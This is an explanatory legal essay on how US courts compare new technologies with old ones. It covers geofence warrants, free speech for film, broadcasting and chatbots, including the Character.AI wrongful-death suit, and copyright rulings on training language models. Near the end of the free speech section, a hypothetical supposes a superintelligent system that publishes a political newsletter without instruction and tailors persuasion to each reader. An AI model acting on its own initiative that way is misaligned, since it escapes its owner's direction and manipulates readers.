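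Chatrie's case was weaker than Carpenter's on the last two rows. Two hours of Location History contain about 60 entries, while a week of cell-site records contains about 700. Under the result model of precedent, an earlier case controls only if the new case is at least as strong on every scale, so *Carpenter* would not have decided Chatrie's case. Kagan had to show that neither difference mattered.

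### No time limit and no opt-in exception

The government proposed a grace period, during which police could look at location data without conducting a search. Kagan answered that two hours is long enough to reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally, and that police can choose exactly which place and time to examine. She added that courts had never used the amount of information police obtained to decide whether they had conducted a search. The officer who saw only a rug had still searched the house, and the recordings in *Katz* lasted just 18 minutes altogether.

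Her most original argument was that the threat comes from the government's access to a database of everybody's movements, and that picking out two useful hours afterwards does not reduce that access. On this view, the Court would measure the data police can choose from instead of the data they receive. By that measure, *Chatrie* is at least as strong a case as *Carpenter*.

A time limit would also have been hard to apply. Kagan asked whether the line should fall at two hours, six hours or a day, and whether an officer could request one morning's data and then start again after lunch. The government's lawyer conceded that tracking a person into a home for two hours would probably be a search, but said Chatrie had not gone home. Kagan replied that police cannot know in advance where the data will lead, so whether they are searching cannot depend on what they find.

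The government also argued that Chatrie had chosen to share his data, since only about a third of Google's account holders used the service. Kagan pointed out that Google repeatedly urged people to turn it on, and warned owners of Android phones that their devices would not "work correctly" without it. Google did not tell them in the prompt how often it would record their location. Sending an email or saving a photograph on a phone also takes a deliberate step. If people gave up protection with every such step, *Carpenter* would protect them only if they carried their phones without using them.

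### Gorsuch's property route

Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that the police had conducted a search but rejected the privacy test from *Katz*. He could not tell whether the test depends on the privacy people do expect or the privacy they should expect, and he thought judges were the wrong people to decide either. He also asked why two hours of digital tracking invades privacy if an officer may follow a person for just as long.

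Gorsuch would have asked whether the data were among Chatrie's "effects", a word that in 1791 covered most personal property. Under Google's terms, the data were the user's information, and Chatrie could edit, export or delete them. Virginia and many other states class computer data as property. Chatrie did not give up ownership of the data by letting Google store them, just as a driver does not give up ownership of a car by handing the keys to a valet.

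This approach gives judges documents and statutes to consult, which helps when social expectations about a technology have not formed. But it makes constitutional protection depend partly on a company's contract. If Google had written that the data belonged to Google alone, Chatrie's claim would have been weaker, though the police would have learned just as much about him.

### The dissents

Alito first objected that the Court should not have decided the case. Even if the search was unlawful, prosecutors could probably still use the evidence under *Leon*, the 1984 decision about police who rely on a warrant in good faith. Google had also moved Location History from its own servers to users' phones in July 2025, and said it could no longer answer such warrants. Justice Clarence Thomas joined this part of the dissent. Kagan replied that the appeals court could reconsider the good-faith question.

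On the merits, Alito compared Google to the bank in *Miller* because Google used its customers' data for its own business. He imagined a travel agency that kept a record of a client's trips with the client's permission. He argued that during the country's first century, a grand jury could have demanded that record without conducting a search. He also thought *Carpenter* weighed against finding a search, since the data covered a short period, centered on a public place, and came from a service Chatrie could have left off.

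Alito asked where the protection would now stop. Bank and card records can also reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or a donation to a church, yet police still do not need a warrant for them. He raised the same question about Amazon purchases, Google searches and Venmo payments. The majority gave no general answer. When data show a phone's location, lower courts can no longer rely on the amount of data, which was one of the considerations Tokson found most often.

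In a single paragraph, Justice Amy Coney Barrett accepted *Carpenter* but agreed with Alito that Chatrie could not reasonably expect privacy here, because he had moved about in public and had chosen to let Google have the data. She and Kagan both claimed to follow *Carpenter* but disagreed about the result, which is good evidence that the decision left judges a choice.

### What the Court left open

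The Supreme Court left open whether the search was lawful and sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Richmond. That court must consider whether the police had probable cause for each step and whether the warrant described each step precisely enough. Chatrie argues that the first step resembled the general warrants of the colonial period, which let officials search almost anywhere. He also objects that the warrant let the officers choose whose data to examine more closely.

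Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that at least the second and third steps were invalid. Police had first asked for further data on all 19 users and narrowed the list to nine only because Google insisted. The data for three of those nine showed trips to or from homes, a school or a hospital.

Google's change in 2025 removed the main source of such data, but the decision is still relevant. Apple, Lyft, Snapchat and Uber have also received geofence warrants, although Google was the only company known to comply. Google received 982 of them in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020.

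### Equilibrium-adjustment

The legal scholar Orin Kerr offered an explanation for this pattern in *An Equilibrium-Adjustment Theory of the Fourth Amendment* (2011). He argued that courts tighten the rules when a new technology makes it much easier for police to gather evidence, and loosen them when technology helps criminals hide, in both cases to restore the earlier balance. For example, in 1925 the Supreme Court let police search cars without a warrant if they had probable cause, because a car could leave before an officer could get a warrant.

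The theory fits *Kyllo*, *Riley* and *Carpenter* well, and both *Chatrie* and *Kyllo* describe the Court's task as preserving an older level of privacy. It fits *Olmstead* badly, since wiretaps gave police a powerful new tool and the Court did not respond for 39 years. Kerr thinks judges should sometimes wait until a technology stabilizes. That is sensible advice, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a court that has not adjusted the rules may be waiting.

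A more serious difficulty is choosing which balance to restore. Kagan and Alito both appealed to the past in *Chatrie*, Kagan stressing that police once could not reconstruct everybody's movements and Alito that they could demand a business's records. Both descriptions are plausible, but they lead to opposite results. Gorsuch's doubts about judges' ability to measure expectations apply here too, since a judge must estimate how much power police had before and how much they have gained.

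Alito and Taft also thought that legislatures should set more of the rules. Taft noted in *Olmstead* that Congress could ban the use of wiretap evidence. A legislature can set a time limit or a reporting rule without deriving it from an earlier case, which the justices found so hard to do in *Chatrie*. But a person whom the police have already searched cannot wait for a new statute, and the Constitution is supposed to protect people even when a legislature prefers not to.

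### From degree to kind

The Court has used the same facts to distinguish some precedents and extend others. In *Carpenter*, the precision and reach of phone records made them "qualitatively different" from the bank slips in *Miller*. Those features also made the records a stronger case for finding a search than the satellite tracker in *Jones*, just as Location History was a stronger case than cell-site records. Police can follow people with a beeper, a satellite tracker or a phone, each at lower cost and in greater detail than the one before. No decision establishes how much detail turns permissible following into a search, though by 2026 the Court no longer asked that question for phone location data.

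The courts' gradual approach worked because much stayed the same from case to case. Each time, a government officer wanted to find out something about a person, and judges could ask what an officer would have learned without the device. Even Brandeis, who looked furthest ahead, was anticipating more effective ways for officials to discover what people wish to hide.

A superintelligent system could make that comparison much less useful. Suppose police gave such a system only public posts, court records and photographs of streets, and it inferred who was ill, who was having an affair and who was planning a theft. The police would have collected only what people had exposed to the public, which *Katz* leaves unprotected. A defense lawyer could cite *Carpenter*, where movements that anyone might have seen became private once combined in a record. But the Court could compare that record to following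 someone for a very long time. No amount of following would produce the system's conclusions, so a judge could not measure the intrusion by asking how many officers it would once have taken.

Brandeis's broader principle would cover such a system, since he wanted to protect thoughts and emotions from government intrusion by any means. A judge who relied on it would argue from the amendment's purpose, with the surveillance cases as support. The cases also would not apply to a private company that used the system to watch people for its own purposes, because the Fourth Amendment restrains the government and those who act for it. In *Katz*, the Court left protecting people's privacy from one another largely to state law.

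## Free speech: from film and radio to chatbots

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech, or of the press". Its drafters knew sermons, pamphlets and newspapers, so lawyers have argued about whether each later medium is like these. A court must decide whether the medium carries speech at all, because a legislature can regulate almost anything else like ordinary trade. If it does, the court must also decide how closely to examine the law. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that it has a compelling reason and restricts no more speech than necessary, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires only an important reason and a reasonable fit between that reason and the law. Courts have often settled both questions by comparing the new medium with an older one.

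### Film: circus or newspaper

In 1913 Ohio set up a board to examine every film before anyone could show it in the state. The board could approve only films "of a moral, educational or amusing and harmless character". A distributor sued, arguing that films taught science and history and spread opinions. It described the exchanges that rented out films as circulating libraries.

The Supreme Court unanimously upheld Ohio's film censorship law in *Mutual Film Corporation v. Industrial Commission of Ohio* (1915). Justice Joseph McKenna conceded that films may be "mediums of thought, but so are many things", including the circus and the theater, which states already licensed. He called film exhibition "a business pure and simple". He thought films especially dangerous because they were attractive and drew men, women and children together. The ruling concerned only Ohio's constitution, since the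 Court did not yet apply the First Amendment to the states.

The Court took up the First Amendment question in *Joseph Burstyn, Inc. v. Wilson* (1952). New York had licensed *The Miracle*, an Italian film, and a theater had shown it for about eight weeks. After receiving hundreds of letters and telegrams for and against it, state officials watched the film, judged it "sacrilegious" and revoked the license. The Court held that a state could not ban a film on that ground.

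Justice Tom Clark tested McKenna's reasons by asking whether they would also take protection away from print. Publishers sell books and newspapers for profit, so profit could not justify treating film differently. Neither could entertainment, since novels also entertain and can carry propaganda. If films did have a greater capacity for evil, that might affect how far a state could control them, but it would not put them outside the First Amendment. None of these answers depends on sound, although Clark noted that talking pictures arrived eleven years after *Mutual Film*, which might suggest that film had changed rather than the law.

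Clark added that films need not follow exactly the same rules as other media. "Each method tends to present its own peculiar problems," he wrote, but the basic principles of free speech "do not vary". Later courts have relied on one half of this passage or the other, depending on which supported their decision.

### Radio and the shortage of frequencies

The Supreme Court applied the first half to radio in *Red Lion Broadcasting Co. v. FCC* (1969). A preacher had attacked the journalist Fred Cook on a small Pennsylvania station, and federal rules required the station to give Cook free time to reply. Broadcasters argued that they had the same right as anyone else to decide what to say and to refuse to carry their opponents' views.

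The Court cited *Burstyn* for the idea that differences between media can justify different rules. Two stations on one frequency drown each other out, just as two people who talk at once cannot understand each other. The government therefore had to choose who could broadcast, and could ask those it chose to share the frequency. The Court put the rights of listeners above those of broadcasters. The broadcasters argued that technology had ended the shortage of frequencies, but the Court found that new uses had kept pace with the additional capacity.

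Five years later, in *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Court considered a Florida law that gave political candidates the right to reply in newspapers that had attacked them. It struck the law down unanimously without discussing *Red Lion*. The Court reasoned that choosing what to print was an editor's job and that the state could not take it over.

The two laws did nearly the same thing, so the results depended on how the Court viewed each medium. In *Red Lion* it reasoned from the interests of listeners and the limited airwaves, and in *Tornillo* from the editor's freedom to decide what to print. But newspapers were scarce too. By the 1970s many cities had only one daily, and for a resident with no printing press, answering it in print was about as hard as starting a radio station. The Court never fully explained why a physical limit on the number of stations could justify such a law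 when an economic limit on the number of newspapers could not.

### Cable television and the choice not to compare

Cable television had no shortage of frequencies, but a single company usually controlled the wire into each home. Operators had to rent some channels to outsiders (leased access) and often had to set others aside for the community (public access). A 1992 law let operators refuse indecent programs on both kinds of channel. It also required them to block any indecent leased programs they did carry unless a subscriber asked for them. In *Denver Area Educational Telecommunications Consortium v. Federal Communications Commission* (1996), the Supreme Court upheld the power to refuse programs on leased channels, but struck down the similar power over public access channels and the blocking rule.

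The justices disagreed about whether to compare cable to anything else. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for four of them, declined to settle on one analogy while the technology and the industry were changing fast. He asked instead whether each provision addressed a very important problem without restricting speech too much. Justice David Souter agreed, and warned against saying the final word about a medium whose future nobody could predict.

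Justice Anthony Kennedy, joined by Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, thought judges had a duty to compare new cases with settled categories. He argued that these categories let speakers know in advance how a court will treat them and stop judges from lowering the standard when they dislike the speech. He compared public access channels to a public forum, which is property the government has opened for speech, and would have struck down all three provisions. Justice Clarence Thomas compared the operators to newspapers. According to the Supreme Court's summary of the opinions, he thought operators generally deserve much the same protection as print. He therefore saw a law that let an operator refuse a program as restoring a freedom that the access rules had taken away.

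Breyer's approach resembles Sunstein's advice to decide narrowly and leave theory for later. Its advantage was that it bound nobody to a bad comparison. But Kaiser, in *The Future of Cable Regulation Under the First Amendment*, objects that the test was ad hoc and borrowed an approach that courts had used only for broadcasting. If so, Breyer still relied on an analogy but left it unstated, which made it harder to challenge.

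### The internet and video games

A year later, the Court was willing to compare the internet with older media. The Communications Decency Act of 1996 had made it a crime to send indecent material to minors online. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the government defended the law by citing a 1978 decision that let regulators punish a radio station for broadcasting a comedian's monologue about swear words. Justice John Paul Stevens found that the reasons for treating broadcasting differently did not apply to the internet, which had no long history of government licensing and no shortage of space, and whose users rarely came across indecent material by accident. He wrote that anyone with a phone line could become a pamphleteer or a town crier.

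*Red Lion* rested on the shortage of broadcast frequencies. The internet had no such shortage, so the Court declined to extend *Red Lion* and gave the internet the same protection as print. Stevens added that the law, though meant to protect children, would have silenced speech between adults because it was hard to check ages online, a problem that Lessig later made famous.

In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors. Justice Antonin Scalia reasoned that games, like books and films, communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. California had argued that players control the violence. Scalia called this "nothing new", because readers of choose-your-own-adventure books also decide what happens. He quoted Richard Posner, who had written in an earlier arcade-game case that all literature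 is interactive, and "the better it is, the more interactive". Scalia also quoted Clark's remark that the basic principles do not vary, but left out the part about each medium's peculiar problems.

Justice Samuel Alito, joined by Chief Justice John Roberts, agreed that California's law was invalid, but only because it was too vague. He warned against assuming that a new technology is fundamentally the same as something familiar. He said that games might soon let players feel the blows they strike, and that legislators might understand the consequences better than judges. The Court was similarly cautious about new technology in *TikTok v. Garland* (2025).

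Alito's warning is sensible, but it leaves open which differences matter. Scalia's comparison is more definite, and it was fair on the facts because designers had created every character and scene in the games. A court that now applies *Brown* to software that composes its own replies has to ask whether there is a speaker, which nobody needed to ask about the games.

### Editors and algorithms

In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or rank their users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent challenges to both laws back to the lower courts because those courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. Justice Elena Kagan still wrote that a company that selects and arranges posts for a feed acts as an editor. She relied on *Tornillo* and on *Hurley* (1995), in which the organizers of a Boston parade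 won the right to choose who marched. She left open how to treat feeds that respond only to what users do online.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked how far the comparison with an editor applies. If people decide to remove certain posts and write an algorithm to find them, the algorithm carries out their decision. But a platform's owners might "hand the reins" to an AI tool and tell it only to remove hateful content. Barrett asked whether a human being would then have made an expressive choice about any particular post, and said only that the answer might be different.

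Editors delegate all the time, which is a reason to doubt that delegation alone affects First Amendment protection. The First Amendment protects a newspaper's sports pages even if the owner never reads them. But the owner has delegated to a sports editor, who also has rights. When an AI system picks the posts, no one with rights chooses any individual post, although the owner chose the system and may have told it what to look for.

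A federal trial court in San Jose took a different approach in August 2026, when it denied motions by several large technology companies. According to Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which sharply criticizes the ruling, the court treated blocking speech as protected but recommending it as unprotected. That is hard to reconcile with the editor comparison, since an editor who puts a story on the front page is also recommending it.

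### *Garcia* and the talking cat

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself after months of conversation with chatbots on Character.AI, a platform where people talk to invented characters, in his case mostly ones modeled on *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, Character Technologies, for wrongful death and negligence, among other claims. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that the First Amendment protected the chatbots' output.

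Bomboy (2025), in *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, set out the arguments two weeks before the ruling. The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech "regardless of its source". This right has some support in cases such as *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask for foreign communist mail before the post office would deliver it. The company also quoted Scalia's observation that the First Amendment refers in substance to "speech, not speakers", and compared its characters to those in video games.

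Garcia's lawyers replied by citing the case of Blackie the Talking Cat. Blackie's owners had trained him to make sounds like human words and collected contributions from passersby in Augusta, Georgia. They sued when the city demanded a business license. A federal appeals court refused to consider Blackie's right to free speech because a cat is not a person, and added that "Blackie can clearly speak for himself." The company answered that this passage, three joking sentences in a footnote, did not address the rights of listeners.

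On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway refused to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. Akin's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025) notes that she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. But she found that it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". (An LLM, or large language model, is the kind of system that produces a chatbot's text.) Showing that a chatbot resembled protected media was not enough because, as Courthouse News quotes her, "the decision turns on how Character A.I. is similar to the other mediums". She was "not prepared" to hold that its output was speech, and found Barrett's remarks in *Moody* instructive.

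Conway was right to ask how chatbots are similar to protected media such as video games. Her question matches the fourth step in the analogy from ginger beer to face cream, which is to explain why a shared feature matters. Video games and chatbots both have characters, but *Brown* protected games because they communicate ideas. The company could have argued that chatbots also communicate ideas, or that users help to write the story. Conway did not explain which similarity would have been enough, so the next company to argue the point could learn little from her order.

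She also qualified her conclusion with the words "at this stage". *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025), on Eric Goldman's blog, reads this as a sign of discomfort and finds it odd that the company did not claim to be either the listener or the publisher. The company may have avoided calling the chatbot's words its own speech because that would make it easier to hold the company responsible for them.

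### The case for treating output as speech

The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), a free speech group, asked Conway to let an appeals court review the question at once. In its brief, FIRE (2025) argued that she was wrong to start from the observation that a chatbot is not a person. It said the rights at issue belonged to the people who built and used the software, and that nobody in the case had claimed rights for the software itself.

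Developers choose the training material, reward some answers over others and write standing instructions. The EFF, a digital rights organization that filed a separate brief jointly with the Center for Democracy and Technology, gives the example that if a developer tells the people rating a model's answers about climate change to prefer those that match the scientific consensus, the model will tend to express that view. Users contribute to the answers through their requests. FIRE points out that courts have also refused to separate making speech from the finished product, since a state that could ban writing would not need to ban books.

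This argument is convincing for the climate example, where someone chose the view that the output expresses. It is weaker for a sentence that nobody chose or expected. A developer who trains a model to be friendly has chosen its manner, but has not decided what it will tell a boy in a particular conversation. At a congressional panel hosted by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, called some of the things developers do expressive, but rejected the views that everything about these systems is speech or that nothing is.

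Both free speech groups warn that if chatbot output had no protection, governments could ban chatbots that criticize officials. This is their best argument, but it doesn't prove that output is always speech. A court could strike down such a ban because the government was trying to control what citizens read, which wrongs the readers whoever or whatever wrote the text.

FIRE also argues that chatbot output must be speech because people sue over output that defames them, and only speech can defame. The argument exposes an awkward inconsistency, but it doesn't establish whether the Constitution protects chatbot output. English courts punished libel long before the First Amendment existed, so a judge could hold a company liable for publishing a false statement without deciding that question.

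Conway declined to send the question to an appeals court, and the case later settled. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?* (Lyons, 2026) says Conway "punted" and argues that many outputs are protected. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) also calls the ruling unfortunate. By contrast, *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that courts should hold the companies accountable for the harm.

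Calling chatbot output speech would not have settled how much control a state may have over it. *Burstyn* separated that question from whether a medium is protected at all. The EFF accepts that governments can regulate chatbots and address the harms they cause, if the rules are tailored to those harms. A rule requiring a chatbot to stop role-play when a child mentions suicide would be much more likely to survive a First Amendment challenge than a ban on sad stories.

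### Does speech need intent?

Garcia's lawyers argued that words are speech only if someone means something by them. They relied on *Texas v. Johnson* (1989), in which the Supreme Court protected a man who burned an American flag in protest. The Court asked whether he had intended to convey a particular message. The lawyers said that language models have no intentions in the human sense. Character Technologies answered that the intent test does not apply to "pure speech".

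The company had the better reading of the precedent. Courts ask about intent when someone burns a flag because people also burn cloth for other reasons. They can skip that question for a book only because somebody wrote it, which may not be true of a chatbot's reply. Garcia's argument is therefore weak as an application of *Johnson* but much stronger as a claim that an old rule's premise no longer holds.

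*The Listener's First Amendment* proposes to avoid the problem by asking whether what the user received had meaning. A court can answer this from the text, without looking for a mind behind it. The article acknowledges a danger in this approach. Almost every product comes with words, so a company could invoke its customers' right to read those words to challenge ordinary consumer protection rules. The legal scholar Genevieve Lakier calls this a "Lochner problem," after a 1905 decision that struck down a limit on bakers' working hours.

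Intent is a difficult question even when everyone agrees that there is speech. A public figure who sues for libel must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. In *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, Calvert (2026) describes activist Robby Starbuck's suit against Google over statements from its AI tools. Starbuck's lawyers base their theory of malice, which Calvert calls "sensational", on statements a chatbot allegedly produced that incriminated Google. Without a theory of this kind, the actual malice rule could protect a company because no one there had looked at the statement.

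### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, has challenged several state laws on First Amendment grounds. The cases concern different things that one might call speech, and no court has issued a final decision in any of them.

A 2024 Colorado law required developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, claiming that the law would force it to replace the pursuit of truth with the state's views on subjects such as racial justice. The federal government joined xAI's side two weeks later. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser* page shows that a judge paused enforcement on April 27 with the state's agreement, and that the pause also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026)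 reports that Colorado had repealed the original rules by July. The docket listed no ruling on free speech by mid-November.

xAI's comparison works better for some systems than others. If a state told Grok how to discuss racial justice, it would be regulating opinions. But a system that scores loan applications produces a decision about a person, and a lender who refuses loans by race cannot defend the refusals as speech. The Colorado law was aimed largely at decisions of this second kind.

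In *xAI v. Bonta*, xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The law lists twelve topics, including where the data came from and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that xAI calls this compelled speech and wants strict scrutiny, while California compares the summaries to factual information about a product. On March 4, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law. He treated the disclosures as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny.

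A federal appeals court heard the case on November 18. Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not ruled by November 28, and the law remained in force. According to the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) page, its brief in favor of transparency argues that users need the information to make decisions as consumers and citizens. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that some legal experts worry a win for xAI could undo other disclosure rules.

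The summaries in this appeal are a company's statements about its product, and the parties disagree only about how much protection such statements deserve. The appeal will therefore not decide whether a chatbot's output is speech. Whatever the court decides, its reasoning would carry over easily to a much more capable system, because the developer would still be making the statement.

xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI tools that create fake nude images of people, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. According to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a federal judge refused on September 4 to block the ban, mainly because xAI had waited three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. The company appealed. Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* adds that the judge found the balance of interests heavily in the state's favor. That ruling too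 says little about whether the images are speech.

The next ruling on chatbot output may come from Florida. A widow claims that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. She has told a federal court that the First Amendment does not protect OpenAI from her suit, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. As of early December 2026, no appeals court had settled whether AI output is speech.

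### When nobody directs the system

Suppose a superintelligent system, without any instruction, starts a political newsletter that millions of people read. Its owner learns about it from press reports. A state then bans AI systems from publishing anything about elections. The table shows how far each basis for free speech protection would apply.

| Basis for protection | Where it carried the argument | The undirected newsletter |
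|---|---|---|
| A human speaker | *Brown*: designers had created the games | Fails, since no person wrote it or asked for it |
| A human editor | *Tornillo* and *Moody* | Mostly fails, unless the owner reviews it and keeps it running |
| Intent to convey a message | *Johnson*, and Garcia's argument | Uncertain, because a court would have to decide whether the system has intentions |
| Listeners | *Lamont*, and the right Conway accepted | Survives, because people still want to read it |

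The AI's owner would have trouble claiming to be the speaker. In a 2025 ruling on video games that FIRE quotes, a federal judge in Illinois applied the First Amendment because humans had developed the algorithms and intended the algorithms' output. The judge was thankful that computers do not yet command people "on their own initiative". This reasoning supports protecting today's games, but it does not cover a system that acts on its own initiative.

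Intent could become easier to show as systems improve. A superintelligent system might explain exactly what it meant by an article and revise it when readers misunderstood. Garcia's lawyers argued that a chatbot's words were unintended, which would be harder to argue about such a system. But intent alone would not give the system rights. The judges denied Blackie free speech rights because he was a cat, even though he may have meant something by his sounds.

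The readers would have the best case, because their right does not depend on who wrote the newsletter and the state has singled out a political subject. *Reno* would also help them. Its reasons concerned the medium rather than the author, and they apply to newsletters, which are not scarce and which nobody has to open.

The right to receive speech, however, depends on the premise that readers can judge for themselves what they read. A judge might doubt that premise if the system could predict which sentence would change each reader's mind and wrote each of them a separate newsletter. There would then be better evidence for McKenna's worry about films, which Clark rejected as a reason to deny protection. Under *Burstyn*, that evidence would be relevant to how much the state may regulate, perhaps by requiring a label or forbidding individually targeted messages during a campaign.

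Listeners' interests also cannot justify protecting messages that the system sends only to other AI agents, because no human loses anything to read if those messages are restricted. Many of the system's words would be acts, such as an order to sell shares or a command that opens a floodgate. Courts have long punished fraud and criminal threats even though people commit them with words, and they would not need a new analogy to do the same here.

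## Copyright, property and liability: competing comparisons for one technology

Private law settles what people and companies owe one another, including who may use whose property and who pays for an injury. Judges in this field also compare new technologies with old ones, and can often let an activity continue but make someone pay for it. In three older decisions, about a reservoir, a car and a flight path, judges kept one reason behind an old rule and dropped another.

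### A reservoir, a car and a flight path

John Rylands, a Lancashire mill owner, hired contractors to build a reservoir. The contractors found old mine shafts under the site and did not seal them properly. In December 1860 the water burst through and flooded Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, and English law did not generally make people pay for the carelessness of independent contractors.

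In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1866), Justice Colin Blackburn compared the escaped water to straying cattle, whose owner had to pay for the grass they ate even if he had taken every care. Blackburn reasoned that the cattle owner was liable because he had brought onto his land, for his own purposes, something likely to do damage if it escaped, and he applied that reason beyond animals. Fletcher won, and the House of Lords upheld the decision in 1868, though Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

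Blackburn also had to answer a competing comparison with collisions on roads and at sea, whose victims had to prove carelessness. He replied that people who travel accept some risk, while Fletcher had accepted none from whatever his neighbor chose to build. Some American courts were not persuaded. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), where a steam boiler exploded and landed on a neighbor's property, a New York court required proof of negligence. It reasoned that everyone gives up some protection in return for the benefits of factories, dams and railroads.

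The makers of that boiler also escaped liability. Their case is the steam boiler case on Levi's list, which Cardozo made obsolete in *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916). Buick had sold the car to a dealer, the one person almost certain not to use it. Cardozo kept the principle that a maker must take care when its product could foreseeably endanger life, but rejected the idea that this duty comes from a contract.

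Chief Judge Willard Bartlett dissented. The car had been going eight miles an hour, and he thought a bad wheel at that speed was no more dangerous than one on a horse-drawn carriage. That was true of this accident, but Cardozo was considering what cars could do. Cardozo still required MacPherson to show that Buick had been careless, rather than adopting strict liability. MacPherson did so by proving that a reasonable inspection would have revealed the defect.

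*United States v. Causby* (1946) was a constitutional case about compensation that depended on what a landowner owns. Thomas and Tinie Causby raised chickens near an airport outside Greensboro, North Carolina. Military planes passed 67 feet above their house, and about 150 chickens died after flying into the walls in fright. Under an old common-law maxim, a landowner owned everything up to the sky, which would have made every airline flight over private land a trespass.

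Justice William O. Douglas wrote that this doctrine "has no place in the modern world". He rejected unlimited ownership of the air above land but kept the reasoning that people need the air just above their land to build and live on it. The flights were low and frequent enough to ruin the chicken farm, so the government had to pay, but the planes could keep flying.

### Alsup: training as learning to write

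Copyright lets authors stop others from copying their work. The main American defense is fair use, which judges decide by weighing four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user copied, and the effect on the market for it. A use with a new purpose, which judges call transformative, is more likely to qualify. In rulings two days apart in June 2025, two judges of the same federal court in California applied these factors to language models trained on books.

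The two cases were close to a natural experiment. Both developers had downloaded books from pirate collections, and both judges applied the same statute under the same appeals court, but the judges disagreed about one comparison.

The authors who sued Anthropic argued that training Claude was like using books to teach a person to read and write, and that they could therefore forbid it. In the *Order on Fair Use* (2025), the ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California used the same comparison against them. He considered it unthinkable to make readers pay each time they reread a book, remember it or draw on it in their own writing, and concluded that authors had no right to stop others from learning from their books.

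Alsup assumed that the models had memorized many books almost word for word. He still called the training "exceedingly transformative", because the authors did not allege that any infringing text had reached users. Software between the model and users filtered out such text, similar to the way Google limits how much of a scanned book its search tool shows.

Alsup used a similar comparison for market harm. The authors feared competition from large numbers of new books. He answered that teaching schoolchildren to write well could also produce "an explosion of competing works", and that copyright law does not protect authors from such competition. According to Goodwin's *District Court Issues AI Fair Use Decision* (2025), he found that training "did not and will not displace demand" for copies of the authors' books. On this reasoning, evidence of lost sales would have helped the authors only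 if the new books copied theirs.

### Chhabria: "inapt analogy"

In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is transformative but called his comparison to schoolchildren an "inapt analogy". Chhabria wrote that one person can use a language model to generate countless competing works in a tiny fraction of the time it would otherwise take.

Chhabria called the resulting harm market dilution. He doubted that it would affect Robert Caro's famous biography of Lyndon Johnson, but expected it to hurt lesser-known biographies. Publishers Weekly's *Meta Wins AI Copyright Case but Judge Writes Roadmap for Authors' Revenge* quotes his concern that AI-generated books could keep "the next Agatha Christie" from selling enough to continue writing.

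Meta won anyway. The thirteen authors argued mainly that its model, Llama, could reproduce passages from their books and that Meta had deprived them of license fees for training. Chhabria found that Llama could not reproduce enough text to matter, and that authors have no right to a market for training licenses. The plaintiffs offered no evidence of dilution. Because Meta's use was highly transformative, they needed to win "decisively" on market harm (Chhabria, quoted in Sookman, 2025, *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*).

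Both developers therefore won on training, but the rulings differ on what could help future authors. Proof that AI books are crowding out human ones could win the case under Chhabria's approach but is irrelevant under Alsup's.

### What the two judges disagreed about

Alsup and Chhabria agreed that people and models both learn from books and then produce competing ones. They disagreed about why copyright law lets people do this freely. One possible reason is that copyright protects only an author's own expression, so books that copy none of it may lawfully compete in any number, however fast a machine produces them. Another is that human learners leave authors enough income to keep writing, in which case speed and volume matter a great deal. Chhabria took the second view, describing the incentive to create as the most important consideration in copyright law.

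The Copyright Alliance, a rights-holder group, also considers the schoolchildren comparison absurd. Its *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* points to generative AI's speed, scale and ability to memorize works. Alsup's comparison also overlooks that a person can read a book without copying it, and that the law does not treat a memory as a copy. Anthropic copied each book many times to train its models, so unlike an ordinary reader, it needed the fair use defense.

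The two cases were an imperfect experiment, because the plaintiffs offered different arguments and evidence, and Chhabria was answering Alsup rather than ruling independently. But the difference in evidence does not explain why the judges disagreed about the comparison to schoolchildren. Chhabria acknowledged that his account of market dilution came largely from his general understanding of AI, and Alsup treated the threatened competition as legally irrelevant.

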